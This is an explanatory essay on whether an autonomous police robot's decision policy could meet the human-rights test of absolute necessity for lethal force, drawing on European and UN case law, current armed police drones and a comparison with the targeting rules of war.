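# Can a machine decision policy meet the human rights test of absolute necessity for lethal force?

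## The legal test and the machines it would apply to

Human rights law narrowly limits when police may use lethal force. Roughly, the person must threaten someone's life, less harmful means must be insufficient to stop them, and the police must have planned the operation to avoid a killing. These limits developed with human officers in mind. Whether a machine that decides for itself when to fire could comply with them is a newer, unsettled question.

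Suppose a man in a kitchen is holding a knife close to a hostage's neck. Police have sent in a wheeled robot that carries a camera, a microphone, a loudspeaker, pepper spray and a gun. The man is shouting, and he has just raised the knife again after lowering it half a minute ago. If the robot fires, it may kill someone who was about to give up, but if it waits, the hostage may die. It could also talk to the man or use the spray, though the spray might make his arm jerk and cut the hostage.

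If no person makes the choice, the robot's software must contain a decision policy, a rule that maps what the system has observed so far to its next action. In symbols, the action at moment t is a_t = π(o_1, …, o_t), where o_1, …, o_t are everything the sensors have recorded up to then and π is the policy. A programmer can write π by hand, for example "fire if the blade is within ten centimetres of the hostage and closing". Developers can also train a neural network on many recorded or simulated standoffs, and the rule is then encoded in millions of numbers that nobody chose individually.

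The policy takes the whole history as its input, so the lowered knife can still affect its decision if the sensors detected it. The software chooses an action many times a second, and it can keep choosing to wait until the history leads it to choose something else. A police officer decides during the standoff when to stop waiting, whereas a policy's developers settle this beforehand.

Most police robots leave the choice to use force to a person, but *Regulating Police Robots* (2023), a survey of the market, found that they vary in how much they can do without human intervention. With a remotely operated robot, an officer watches the video feed and fires from a distance. In a robot that recommends, software picks out a likely weapon or attacker and proposes a response, which a person accepts or refuses. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, uses sensor data to select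 a target and apply force, without a human choosing that target. *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), by the campaign group Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, uses much the same definition.

The label depends on who decides to use force. A drone that steers itself down a corridor is still remotely operated if a pilot decides when it sprays. Systems that recommend force are harder to classify. If human control means that a person understands the situation and can decide or stop each use of force, an operator who has one second to accept a proposal and no idea how the software arrived at it adds very little.

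### Three texts on killing by the police

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty, is the broadest of the core texts. *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2014), which reviews police powers for the UN Human Rights Council, starts from Article 6 of the Covenant: "No one shall be arbitrarily deprived of his life." The scope of this protection depends largely on the word "arbitrarily", which the article does not define. Heyns takes it to mean unlawful by international standards. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that interprets the Covenant, reads it more widely. Human Rights Watch reports that in its 2019 commentary on the article, the committee counted injustice and lack of predictability among the marks of an arbitrary killing, and asked whether the force was reasonable, necessary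 and proportionate.

Article 2(2) of the European Convention on Human Rights is more specific. A killing does not breach the article if it results from force that is "no more than absolutely necessary" for one of three aims, which the Council of Europe's *The Right to Life*, a handbook on the article, sets out:

- defending any person "from unlawful violence";
- making a lawful arrest, or stopping someone in lawful detention from escaping;
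- lawful action to quell "a riot or insurrection".

Under human rights law, lethal force must be absolutely necessary, and the European Court of Human Rights has had to work out case by case what "absolutely" adds.

Principle 9 of the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990) comes closest to an instruction that an officer could follow. Police may fire at people to protect themselves or others from "the imminent threat of death or serious injury", to prevent "a particularly serious crime involving grave threat to life", to arrest someone who presents that sort of danger and resists, or to prevent that person's escape. They may do so "only when less extreme means are insufficient to achieve these objectives", and they may shoot to kill only when it is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". Principle 4 requires officers to try non-violent means first,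 unless those have failed or have no prospect of working. Principle 10 requires them to identify themselves and give a clear warning, with time for the person to heed it, unless a warning would endanger someone or be pointless.

The two treaties bind the states that have joined them. The United States, where most of the drones described below are based, is a party to the Covenant but not to the European Convention. The Basic Principles are guidance that, according to their preamble, governments "should" take into account. Heyns classes them as "soft law", though he adds that they are widely accepted as authoritative statements of what the law is. The Geneva Academy's *Use of Force in Law Enforcement and the Right to Life* goes further and reports that many of their key norms are widely regarded as binding. In practice the Principles matter because the terms "arbitrarily" and "absolutely necessary"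 give little detail, and a judge deciding whether a particular shot was arbitrary needs a more detailed standard.

The word "imminent" appears in Principle 9 but not in Article 2. A decision policy based only on the wording of Article 2 would have three permitted aims, a very strict standard of necessity and no limit on how far off the threat could be. Heyns treats time as part of necessity, so that police may use force only against an immediate threat, "a matter of seconds, not hours". If this interpretation is right, "absolutely necessary" already includes the time limit. Even Principle 9 uses "imminent" only for the defence of oneself or others, and not for the prevention of a serious crime.

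The permitted aims also differ. Taken literally, Article 2 allows deadly force to make an arrest or put down a riot without requiring any danger to life. Heyns rejects this for intentional killing under his "protect life" principle, which says the state may take a life on purpose only to save another. Under this principle, police must let a fleeing thief go if the thief poses no immediate danger and shooting is the only way to stop the escape. Principle 9 refers only to firearms, but Heyns reads it as covering anything designed and likely to kill, including bombs and drone missiles.

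In the kitchen scenario, the requirement about the aim of force is easy to meet because the robot would be defending the hostage. The only difficulty is necessity. Heyns, following the legal scholar Nils Melzer, divides it into three questions: whether anything short of potentially lethal force can save her, how much force would be enough, and whether the threat is immediate. An officer answers these together, roughly, and explains the answer afterwards, whereas a policy would have to produce an answer to each, or something that has the same effect, every time it ran.

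### Armed police machines in late 2026

No police force appears to deploy a system that decides by itself to use lethal force. The armed police machines in the public record, which is mostly American, are controlled by a person, and in 2025 Human Rights Watch wrote that it expected police to use autonomous weapons in the future. This evidence does not prove that no such system exists, because the record might not include forces that kept one secret or that the English-language press does not cover.

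Police do have remote-controlled machines. *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’* (Har and Lauer, 2022) reports that in 2016 Dallas police became the first to kill a suspect with a robot. A person set off the explosives it carried. Far more departments want drones as flying cameras. *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country* (Lipton, 2026) reported in July that hundreds had met one requirement for programmes that send drones to emergency calls.

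Skydio, an American manufacturer, supplies entire fleets for such programmes, so its attitude to weapons matters a good deal. In June 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that campaigns against armed police robots, drew attention to a podcast interview with Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry. Bry said the company had been wrong to give the impression that it would stop the military from arming its drones, and called such bans "ultimately misguided". EFF concluded that Skydio will not restrict what its customers do with the aircraft. That goes somewhat beyond Bry's remarks, because the interviewer had asked about the military and Bry did not mention police in the passage EFF quotes. EFF has better support for its wider complaint that whether American police arm their drones depends more on manufacturers' scruples than on legislation. Guariglia (2026) made the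 same point on 30 November in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*.

Schools have gone further than police departments. Campus Guardian Angel, a start-up in Austin, Texas, keeps drones in boxes in school hallways. When a teacher presses an alert button, pilots in Austin take control and aim to confront the attacker within 15 seconds, using the drones' cameras and detailed maps of the building (Blad, 2026, *Drones to Stop School Shootings*). The aircraft can flash strobes, sound sirens, spray pepper gel or ram a person at 60 miles an hour, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* (2026), which calls the company Mithril Defense. The newspaper counted at least nine schools due to have them: five in Georgia, three in Florida and one in Colorado. Deltona High School in Florida, with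 about 1,700 pupils, was the first to install the system. As of July, nobody had used the drones against a real attacker.

These drones are operated entirely by remote control. A trained operator decides when to talk, spray or strike, as DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, explains with approval. However, the operators work for a company, and the Basic Principles address law enforcement officials. The company's founder, Justin Marston, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the drones would not break up a schoolyard fight but could respond if a pupil pulled a knife, a situation similar to the kitchen scene. Curtis Lavarello, a school security consultant, told the same newspaper that a remote pilot deciding in a split second might hit a fleeing pupil or mistake a police officer for the attacker. Both would be human errors, and any comparison between a machine and a person has to include them.

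A bill in Congress would bring similar equipment to the police. According to the Office of Senator Jim Justice (2026), the De-escalation Drone Pilot Program Act of 2026 would have the Federal Aviation Administration run a trial of drones that carry "non-lethal" weapons, such as tasers, for hostage-takings, active shooters and similar emergencies. SWAT teams, the police units for high-risk operations, would get faster approval to fly them. A Republican and a Democrat have introduced a companion bill in the House. The office's summary defines an eligible drone by the weapon it carries, regardless of who or what fires it. Heyns points out that weapons sold under labels such as "non-lethal" sometimes kill, which is why "less-lethal" is the better term.

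The legal case for equipment of this kind is reasonable. Under Principle 2, governments should give police a wide range of means, including incapacitating weapons, so that they need guns less often. Under Principle 3, governments should evaluate those weapons carefully to protect bystanders. New means also change what counts as last resort. Curl (2026), in *California Deputies Use Drone To Disarm Suspect in 'Nationwide First'*, reported that in June 2026 sheriff's deputies in Sacramento County, California, used a magnet hanging from a human-piloted drone to take a weapon from a suspect during a standoff. A police force that owns such a drone will find it harder to argue that shooting was the only option.

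Little of the hardware would have to change for a machine to take over the decision. Armed drones already exist, as does video software that its vendors say can recognise a weapon, although Human Rights Watch doubts that it can take in context such as tone of voice or facial expression. There is also commercial pressure to automate the decision. Blad reports that Campus Guardian Angel's crew included five pilots in May 2026 and that the company hopes to serve thousands of schools. Whether it or anyone else will automate the choice to use force is uncertain, but someone will probably be tempted to.

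### Where the views divide

According to Human Rights Watch, the Human Rights Committee said in 2019 that states should not develop or operate autonomous weapons lacking "human compassion and judgment" unless it is established that their use conforms with the right to life. People disagree about whether anyone could ever establish that.

One view is that machines lack the judgement the test requires, because they cannot read a frightened or angry person well enough to know whether killing is the only option left. A second is that the law requires a human to decide each time, however well a machine performs. A third is that the law requires only that the force was in fact necessary and the precautions adequate, so a machine that performed well enough would satisfy it.

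Applying the test to these machines raises four questions. Can anyone write the test as a specification precise enough to build a system to and check it against, when its central terms are "absolutely necessary" and "imminent"? If not, can a system learn the test from data that would consist largely of human decisions, some of them wrong? Can anyone verify before use that the system will comply in situations no tester thought of? And who is accountable if it kills someone who was about to put down a knife?

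## What the courts mean by absolutely necessary

The leading case on the test is *McCann and others v. the United Kingdom* (1995), in which the European Court of Human Rights held that "absolutely necessary" is a stricter standard than the "necessary" that applies when a state restricts rights such as privacy or free speech. The force must be "strictly proportionate" to one of the aims in Article 2(2), and judges must examine how the authorities planned and controlled the operation as well as the shots themselves.

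For someone designing a decision policy, the case law comes down to five requirements:

- the force serves a permitted aim;
- this particular person poses a real threat to life;
- no less harmful means would be adequate;
- the force is strictly proportionate to the aim;
- the authorities planned and ran the operation so as to avoid killing anyone.

The Court does not number them like this, and it often considers the third and fourth together. But governments have lost cases on each of the last four. They can lose on planning even when the person who fired did nothing wrong.

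### The Gibraltar shootings

In early 1988 the British, Spanish and Gibraltar authorities knew that the Provisional IRA, an Irish republican armed group, was planning an attack in Gibraltar, a British territory on Spain's southern coast. They expected a car bomb at the changing of the guard on Tuesday 8 March. The police commissioner wanted to arrest the bombers, and soldiers from the SAS, a British special forces regiment, came to help. Their rules of engagement were close to the human rights test. The soldiers could open fire only if they reasonably believed that someone was about to endanger life and "if there is no other way to prevent this".

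At a midnight briefing before the operation, intelligence officers said that three suspects, Daniel McCann, Mairead Farrell and Sean Savage, would almost certainly be armed. They expected the suspects to drive the bomb in at the last moment, without first parking an empty car to hold the space. The suspects would probably detonate it by radio, because a timer risked killing many civilians, and they might do so if challenged. The soldiers, however, came away certain that the bomb would be a "button job" that a suspect could set off with one press.

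On Sunday 6 March, two days early, Savage parked a white Renault in the area where the guard assembled. McCann and Farrell crossed the border on foot, and all three met and looked at the car. Soldier G, a bomb-disposal adviser who was not an expert in explosives or radio, examined it from outside for less than two minutes and noticed that the aerial was rusty though the car was fairly new. He reported a "suspect car bomb", meaning that he could not rule one out. But the four soldiers who were to make the arrests were told that there was definitely a bomb. One of them later said he had believed this "100 per cent".

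At 3.40 p.m. the commissioner signed control over to the military. Two soldiers caught up with McCann and Farrell as they walked towards the border. McCann looked back and his hand moved across his body, and Farrell seemed to reach for her handbag. The soldiers thought that both were going for the button and shot them. One officer thought the pair had turned because a police car, on its way back to the station, had put on its siren to get through traffic. Savage, a short distance away, spun round at the noise and his arm went down towards his pocket. Two other soldiers shot and killed him. Eight bullets hit Farrell, five hit McCann and sixteen hit Savage.

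None of the three had a weapon or a detonator, and there was no bomb in the Renault. Two days later, Spanish police found 64 kilograms of explosive with timers, not yet primed, in a car in Marbella. The soldiers had been told correctly that the suspects were planning an attack, but almost everything else they had been told was wrong.

The Court accepted that the soldiers honestly believed, on the information they had, that they needed to shoot to save lives, and it held that their actions did not in themselves violate Article 2. It then examined how they had come to that belief and found, by ten votes to nine, that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life.

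The majority criticised the authorities, first, for letting the suspects into Gibraltar despite having their photographs and a surveillance team at the border. If officials thought a bomb was coming, the danger to the population outweighed the risk of having too little evidence for a trial. Second, the authorities made too little allowance for being wrong. The three suspects might have been on a reconnaissance trip, but "a series of working hypotheses" reached the soldiers "as certainties", which made lethal force "almost unavoidable". Third, the soldiers were trained to keep shooting, once they had opened fire, until the suspect was dead, and it was unclear whether anyone had taught them to consider wounding instead. The Court wrote that their "reflex action in this vital respect" lacked the caution that a democratic society expects of law enforcement personnel.

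How officials report uncertainty affects how likely a soldier thinks a threat is. Suppose McCann could have killed people by moving his hand only if four things were true: the car held a bomb, a radio signal would set it off, he was carrying the transmitter, and a single press was enough. If each was 80% likely (an invented figure) and independent of the others, the chance that all four were true was 0.8⁴, or about 41%. A soldier who hears each of the four stated as fact will act as though that chance were 100%.

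A decision policy has the same weakness. If operators enter "bomb present" as a fact, the policy can calculate correctly from that input and still kill someone who posed no threat. A court following *McCann* would ask why they entered it. So even a perfect policy could not guarantee that a killing was lawful, because the test also covers what happens before the policy runs.

The criticism of reflex action counts less clearly against machines, because software could reassess the threat between shots, probably faster than any soldier. However, a policy that started firing when a hand moved towards a pocket, and continued until the body was still, would repeat the fault that the Court found in the SAS operation.

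The nine dissenting judges agreed with the majority about the soldiers but thought it had judged the planning with hindsight. In their view, turning the suspects back at the border, or arresting them and then having to release them, would have warned the IRA and left it free to try again. There was also intelligence that the reconnaissance was already complete. A local inquest jury had returned a verdict of lawful killing by nine to two, though it applied a test of reasonable force, which is less strict than absolute necessity. The majority prevailed by only one vote, but the Court still applies the duty of planning and control. How much error a planner may make remains open to argument.

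### A threat from this person

The list of aims in Article 2(2) is closed, and border control is not on it. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), a summary by the Court's registry that does not bind the judges, describes *Bişar Ayhan v. Turkey* (2021), in which Turkish soldiers fired mortars at people crossing illegally near the Iranian border and one person died. The Court said that the need to control a border could not justify practices that breach the Convention. A machine built only to stop people crossing a line would have trouble meeting the first requirement, that force serve one of the listed aims.

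Arrest is on the list, but the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Nachova and Others v. Bulgaria* (2005) held that it is not by itself reason enough to shoot. Kuncho Angelov and Kiril Petkov, both 21, were conscripts in an army construction corps, serving short prison sentences for repeated absence without leave. In July 1996 they walked away from a building site outside the prison and went to Angelov's grandmother's house in the village of Lesura. They were unarmed and had no record of violence. Four military policemen came to arrest them, under orders to use whatever means the circumstances required. As the two men climbed a fence, the officer in charge, Major G., shouted warnings, fired into the air and then fired at them with an automatic rifle from about 20 metres. He said he had aimed at their feet. Both men died on the way to hospital.

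The Court held that Article 2 prohibited any potentially lethal force here, even if the men would otherwise escape. In principle, such force cannot be absolutely necessary when police know that a person "poses no threat to life or limb" and do not suspect them of a violent offence.

Major G. had followed the Bulgarian regulations, which allowed military police to shoot any fugitive soldier who did not surrender after an oral warning and a warning shot. A programmer could easily turn that rule into code. The Court called the rules fundamentally deficient because they did not require anyone to consider what the fugitive had done or what danger he posed. A clear rule can therefore still fail the test if it leaves out the individualised assessment.

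The wording in *Nachova* covers people who are neither dangerous nor suspected of violence, but it does not settle the case of a fleeing murder suspect who currently threatens nobody. Heyns's "protect life" principle would rule out killing him, but a designer who relied on the *Nachova* wording alone would have to guess.

A threat can also count as "real" even if it turns out not to exist. In *Bubbins v. the United Kingdom* (2005), armed police surrounded a flat in Bedford because they believed there was an intruder inside. The man was in his own home, and the gun he eventually pointed at them was a replica. An officer shot him dead after a siege of about two hours. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation of the right to life. According to its guide, judges cannot substitute their own detached assessment for that of an officer who had to react "in the heat of the moment" to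 a danger he honestly perceived. In such cases the Court relies heavily on the honest belief rule, under which a mistaken killing can be lawful if the agent had good reasons for the belief.

In *Pârvu v. Romania* (2022), by contrast, a police officer shot the wrong man in the head during a planned operation to capture a dangerous fugitive, and the Court held that this was not absolutely necessary. The police also mistook the man's identity in *Bubbins*, but he had done something that looked deadly. That difference matters for any machine that recognises faces, because a match with a wanted list may give police reason to be careful but does not show what the person in front of the camera is about to do.

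The European Court of Human Rights found the requirement met in two French cases. In *Affaire Bouras c. France* (2022), a gendarme, a member of France's military police force, fatally shot a detainee who was attacking the gendarme's colleague in a vehicle during a transfer. The Court accepted that the shot was absolutely necessary. In *Mendy v. France* (2018), which the guide also lists, an officer shot dead a mentally disturbed man who was threatening another man's life with a knife, and the Court considered the force strictly proportionate. *Mendy* is the closest of these cases to the robot in the kitchen, and it suggests that shooting the hostage-taker would not be unlawful in principle. But much would depend on why he lowered the knife, because if he was giving up, the threat may have been ending when the robot fired.

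### Lesser means and the amount of force

A state cannot justify lethal force by the lack of an alternative that it should have supplied. In *Güleç v. Turkey* (1998), security forces facing a violent demonstration had no batons, riot shields, water cannon, rubber bullets or tear gas. They used machine guns, and the applicant's son died. The Court found a violation. Whether a robot's use of lethal force is a last resort therefore depends partly on its equipment. If the kitchen robot carried only a gun, firing might well be its only way to save the hostage, but a court could still ask why the police had sent it in without a loudspeaker or a spray.

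Lesser means also include waiting and ordinary police work. In *Nachova* the Court pointed out that the officers had a jeep, that it was the middle of the day in a small village, and that Angelov had gone to the same address after an earlier escape. The officers could have expected to find him again. None of these facts was visible in the seconds when the men were on the fence. A policy that considered only the weapons at hand would have missed the best alternative to shooting, which was to let the men go and come back later.

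Major G.'s choice of weapon was a separate failing. He had a handgun but used an automatic rifle in automatic mode, and the Court said he "could not possibly have aimed with any reasonable degree of precision". One of the men was shot in the chest, which does not fit well with aiming at the feet, and the Court could not rule out that he had turned round to surrender. Proportionality therefore depends on accuracy as well as the power of the weapon. A machine might have an advantage here if it could place a single shot more reliably than a frightened officer can.

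*Giuliani and Gaggio v. Italy* (2011) shows how much force the Court will accept in a sudden attack. During the 2001 G8 summit in Genoa, demonstrators surrounded and attacked a jeep carrying carabinieri, members of Italy's military police. One of the officers inside fired two shots, one of which killed Carlo Giuliani, who had picked up a fire extinguisher near the vehicle. The Grand Chamber, the Court's largest formation, held that the force was strictly proportionate. People trapped in a small vehicle could reasonably see a serious danger to life, even from someone holding a fire extinguisher rather than a gun. An object-recognition system that sorted things into "weapon" and "not a weapon" would have been little use in assessing that danger, because it came from what people were doing with ordinary objects and from the officers having no way out.

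### How closely the judges look

The European Court of Human Rights applies the same test everywhere, but not always with the same intensity. In *Tagayeva and Others v. Russia* (2017), it said that the degree of scrutiny depends on "whether and to what extent the authorities were in control of the situation". According to the Court's guide, judges in hostage-rescue cases consider whether the authorities had time to reflect and make specific preparations, and whether a general emergency plan existed. They expect the authorities to have more control outside a building than inside it. The more predictable a hazard is, the greater the authorities' duty to protect people from it.

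In 2002 Chechen gunmen took hundreds of people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Security forces pumped in a narcotic gas and stormed the building, and more than 120 hostages died. In *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011), the Court accepted the decision to use the gas and storm the theatre, because the threat to the hostages was real and officials had little control over events inside. It examined the evacuation and medical care much more closely, because the authorities controlled them, and found a violation.

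*Tagayeva* concerned the 2004 school siege at Beslan, in North Ossetia, where more than 330 people died. Security forces fired tank guns, grenade launchers and flame-throwers at the school while hostages were inside. The Court held that this was not absolutely necessary. An emergency gives the authorities some latitude about whether to act, but it does not justify using weapons that strike gunmen and children indiscriminately.

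In early 2025 the Court decided two French cases six weeks apart. They are useful to compare because the Court accepted in both that the officers had grounds to use force.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Affaire Ghaoui c. France* (2025) began with three police officers on night patrol in Tours in April 2009. They saw two men behaving suspiciously in a car park and decided to check them. One, Ryad Ghaoui, had more than €125,000 in drug money in a sports bag. He got into his car and drove towards an officer who was signalling him to stop. A second officer fired twice, and the car struck his colleague, injuring him slightly. One of the bullets left Ghaoui paraplegic. (Article 2 can apply to people who survive, if the force put their lives at serious risk.)

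Some of the evidence went against the officer. A motoring expert thought that someone in the car's path could have stepped clear without serious harm. An investigating judge had serious doubts about whether the second shot was necessary, since the car might already have been turning away. But everyone agreed that the incident took only a few seconds, and a ballistics expert explained that two shots fired in this rapid style are only tenths of a second apart. The Court found no violation because the officer had reacted in the heat of the moment to what he sincerely saw as a danger to a colleague's life, and the French courts' conclusions were neither arbitrary nor manifestly unreasonable.

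In the European Court of Human Rights' *Affaire Fraisse et autres c. France* (2025), the authorities had much longer to prepare. In October 2014 gendarmes were guarding a construction site at Sivens, in southern France, during a weekend of protests against a dam. Shortly after midnight on the Sunday, protesters began throwing stones, burning wood and flares. The gendarmes responded with warnings, then tear gas, then explosive grenades. Rémi Fraisse, a 21-year-old student, walked into the area of the clashes but did not join the violence.

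At 1.45 a.m. a sergeant checked the ground ahead with light-intensifying binoculars and saw nobody. He put them down and went back to his position, which he estimated took three seconds. His loudspeaker was broken, so he shouted a warning without it. Then he lobbed a blast grenade over a fence. It lodged between Fraisse's neck and his backpack and killed him.

The Court did not dispute that the gendarmes were entitled to use force. It found a violation because of how the state had prepared them. French rules at the time gave no clear guidance on which weapon suited which threat. The grenade was exceptionally dangerous, yet no rule forbade lobbing it or required a safe distance, and the sergeant had received no specific training on its dangers. The lighting was poor. The official exercising civil authority had left at 9.30 p.m., and nobody in that role was there to adjust the operation as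 the violence grew.

Dejean de la Bâtie (2025), in a commentary on the case, asks whether police could ever justify the lethal use of an explosive grenade at a protest. The Court did not settle that general question. It objected to the lack of a precise framework for using the grenade but did not rule the weapon out altogether. France had already suspended the grenade two days after Fraisse's death and later withdrew it.

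The outcomes differ mainly because of preparation time. In Tours a chance encounter became dangerous almost at once, whereas at Sivens the state had chosen the weapon, the equipment and the chain of command in advance. A machine with continuous night vision might have detected Fraisse in the three seconds when the sergeant was not looking, but it would not have corrected the other faults in the operation.

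A decision policy is, if anything, further than Sivens was from the split-second decision in the car park. Its developers choose the rules or the training data months before any confrontation, and they have time to test and correct the result. If scrutiny increases with control, judges seem to have little reason to give a policy the latitude they gave the officer in Tours. A government could reply that no developer can foresee every situation, and the Court does ask less of the authorities when a hazard is unpredictable. That reply is fair for truly strange events, but much weaker for a man with a knife, whom any developer of an armed police robot should expect.

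### The same limits outside Europe

The UN Human Rights Committee addresses similar questions in paragraph 12 of General Comment 36, its 2019 commentary on the right to life. It describes lawful defensive force as a last resort, for use only when alternatives have failed or are clearly inadequate. The force must be no greater than the threat strictly requires and must be directed only at the attacker. Police may use potentially lethal force only when strictly necessary to protect life or prevent serious injury from an imminent threat. They may not use it, for example, to stop the escape of a suspect or convict who poses no serious and imminent threat to others. This partly fills the gap in *Nachova*, because it makes the use of force depend on the present danger rather than the seriousness of the past offence.

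The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which hears cases from Latin America and the Caribbean, applied a similar test in *Nadège Dorzema et al. v. Dominican Republic* (2012). Dominican soldiers had chased and fired on a truck carrying Haitian migrants after it failed to stop at a checkpoint, and seven people died. The court required legality, absolute necessity and proportionality, and said that absolute necessity means checking whether less harmful means are available. It held that force does not meet the necessity requirement when people pose no direct danger, even if holding fire means losing the chance to catch them. So a designer could not escape the main requirements by selling the machine outside Europe, although how closely courts review its use will vary.

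### What a machine would need to know

The government has to prove to the Strasbourg court that the force was justified and no more than absolutely necessary, as the Court repeated in *Fraisse*. A state that let a machine decide would therefore need the right information at the time and a record of it afterwards. Sensors could supply some of the information needed for the first four requirements below, though a person's intentions and the likely effect of talking to them are much harder to measure than the position of a knife. The people who sent the machine hold most of the information needed to assess planning and control.

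| Element | Question to answer | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted aim | Does the force serve one of the aims in Article 2(2), such as defending someone from violence? | The purpose and legal basis of the operation; who is in danger, and from whom |
| Real threat to life | Is this person's conduct about to cause death or serious injury? | What the person is doing and has just done; any weapon; distance and time left; signs of surrender; how reliable each observation is |
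| No adequate lesser means | Could talking, waiting, withdrawing or less-lethal force stop the threat in time? | Means available, including people and equipment nearby; what has already failed; the likely effect on this person; the danger of delay |
| Strictly proportionate force | What is the least force that would stop the threat, and has the threat now ended? | The effects and accuracy of each weapon; the position of bystanders; the person's condition after each use of force |
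| Planning and control | Did the authorities prepare and run the operation so as to minimise recourse to lethal force? | The intelligence and its uncertainty; other explanations considered; earlier chances to arrest; equipment, command and medical help |

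## How the test differs from the targeting rules of war

Most of the debate about autonomous weapons concerns war, where humanitarian law often permits a soldier to kill someone who threatens nobody at that moment. The main rules of that law on attack are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Some states, including the United States and Israel, have not joined the Protocol, but its core rules bind them as customary law.

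### The rules on attack

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Combatants are, roughly, the members of a warring side's armed forces, apart from medics and chaplains. Civilians have protection "unless and for such time as" they take a direct part in the fighting, and an attacker who is unsure whether someone is a civilian must assume that they are. A military objective is an object that helps military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and whose destruction would bring a definite military advantage. Nobody may attack a combatant who has surrendered or is defenceless because of wounds or sickness.

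Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is "excessive" compared with the military advantage. The treaty does not specify how many civilian deaths would be excessive for a given advantage.

Under the rule of precautions, attackers must do everything feasible to check what they are aiming at, choose weapons and tactics that spare civilians, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. They must also warn civilians of attacks that may affect them, if circumstances permit. The duty of planning and control in *McCann* is similar, but it also protects the suspect, while these precautions mostly protect civilians.

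| Point | Humanitarian law | Law enforcement rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who may be a target? | A combatant, because of status; a civilian, while taking a direct part in hostilities | Someone whose own conduct threatens life |
| Must the threat be imminent? | Not if the target is a combatant | Yes |
| Must the attacker try capture first? | Generally no, though attackers must accept a surrender | Yes, if arrest or another lesser means would be adequate |
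| Whose harm does proportionality weigh? | Civilians' | Everyone's, including the target's |

Lawyers disagree about whether soldiers must capture a lawful target instead of killing him when they easily could. In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, published guidance on civilians who join in hostilities. The ICRC argued that even against a lawful target, soldiers should use no more force than they actually need to achieve their military purpose. On this reading, they should not kill an unarmed lookout whom they could easily seize. W. Hays Parks, a long-time Pentagon lawyer, replied that this part of the guidance was legally wrong. The treaty contains no explicit duty to capture, which supports his view. Even the ICRC's rule is much weaker than a rule of last resort, because it would not require soldiers to take extra risks to make an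 arrest possible.

### Two men asleep

Suppose two countries are at war, and a private in one of the armies is asleep in his barracks with his rifle locked away. The other side may bomb the building because the private is a combatant and the barracks is a military objective. Being asleep doesn't protect him the way being wounded or having surrendered would. If a civilian cook also sleeps there, the attacker must weigh the cook's life against the military advantage and consider whether attacking at a different hour or using a smaller bomb would spare him. The attacker doesn't have to weigh the private's life or ask whether a patrol could capture him instead.

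Suppose an armed robber who shot a bank guard last week is asleep at home, with a pistol in the bedside drawer. Police know where he is and believe he will rob again. He may well be more dangerous than the private, who might never have fired at anyone. But the police may not shoot him in his bed, even though he lives alone and the shot would endanger no bystander, because he threatens nobody while he sleeps and they can surround the house, wait, or arrest him before he wakes. If he wakes and aims the pistol at an officer, lethal force may become lawful within a second, but it stops being lawful if he drops the gun. The private, by contrast, remains a lawful target all night unless he surrenders or is too badly hurt to fight.

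A thermal camera would produce much the same image of each man.

### Categories and individuals

Many autonomous weapons fire whenever the current sensor reading o_t is in a set T, called the target profile. A naval mine, for instance, may explode when it detects the magnetic field of a large ship and the change in water pressure the ship causes.

A profile can in principle express the rule that applies to the barracks, because the law permits attacks on a category of target and software can recognise members of a category. The commander decides beforehand that the building is a lawful target, that the expected civilian harm is acceptable and that the attack should take place that night. The weapon then only has to find a building of the right shape at the right coordinates.

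No such profile exists for the robber. Even perfect face recognition would not make shooting him lawful. Adding "holding a pistol" to the profile would help, but he might be handing the pistol over. Absolute necessity also requires comparing shooting with everything else the police could do, which depends on facts such as whether officers are outside the door and whether anyone else is in the room. The same image could therefore justify a shot in one operation but not in another. This argument applies only to simple triggers, because a decision policy that takes in the whole history would have more information, including where the officers are and what they have tried.

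*Defending the Boundary* (Brehm, 2017), a study for the Geneva Academy, contrasts categorical targeting with a duty to "individuate" the use of force. Humanitarian law sometimes lets a state target people or things because they belong to a category, and Brehm finds room for autonomous weapons to operate lawfully there. Human rights law imposes procedural requirements and also requires the state to justify force against each person on the facts about that person, an individualised assessment missing from the Bulgarian rules in *Nachova*. Brehm concludes that human rights law leaves "extremely limited" room for autonomous weapons.

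Every rule uses categories, and police training is full of them. A category such as "a man holding a knife to a hostage's neck" describes what someone is doing now, so the person can leave it by putting down the knife. A category based on who someone is or where they are standing, such as "wanted robber" or "person inside the fence", does not indicate whether they threaten anyone. Brehm's distinction therefore counts more strongly against profiles of identity and place than against a policy that tracks conduct closely.

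Even in war, targeting by category works much better for objects than for people. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking humanitarian law. A surrendering soldier, for example, still wears the uniform that matched the target profile a moment earlier. Some objects are also difficult to categorise, such as a civilian bus that becomes a military objective while it carries troops but may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. The ICRC would therefore restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

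### Sentry guns

Brehm applies the distinction to autonomous weapons that guard a boundary, for example around a military camp. A sentry gun is a mounted weapon that covers a fixed zone using cameras or other sensors. Samsung built one, the SGR-A1, for South Korea's border with the North, though the company said it could not fire without a human order. In an autonomous version, the simplest profile would be "any person past this line".

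During active fighting, an army might lawfully use such a gun around its camp. If the army has cleared and marked the zone and has good reason to think that only enemy soldiers would enter, entering is fairly strong evidence that someone is a combatant. The evidence is weaker where a lost farmer or a deserter might enter. The gun would still have to recognise surrender.

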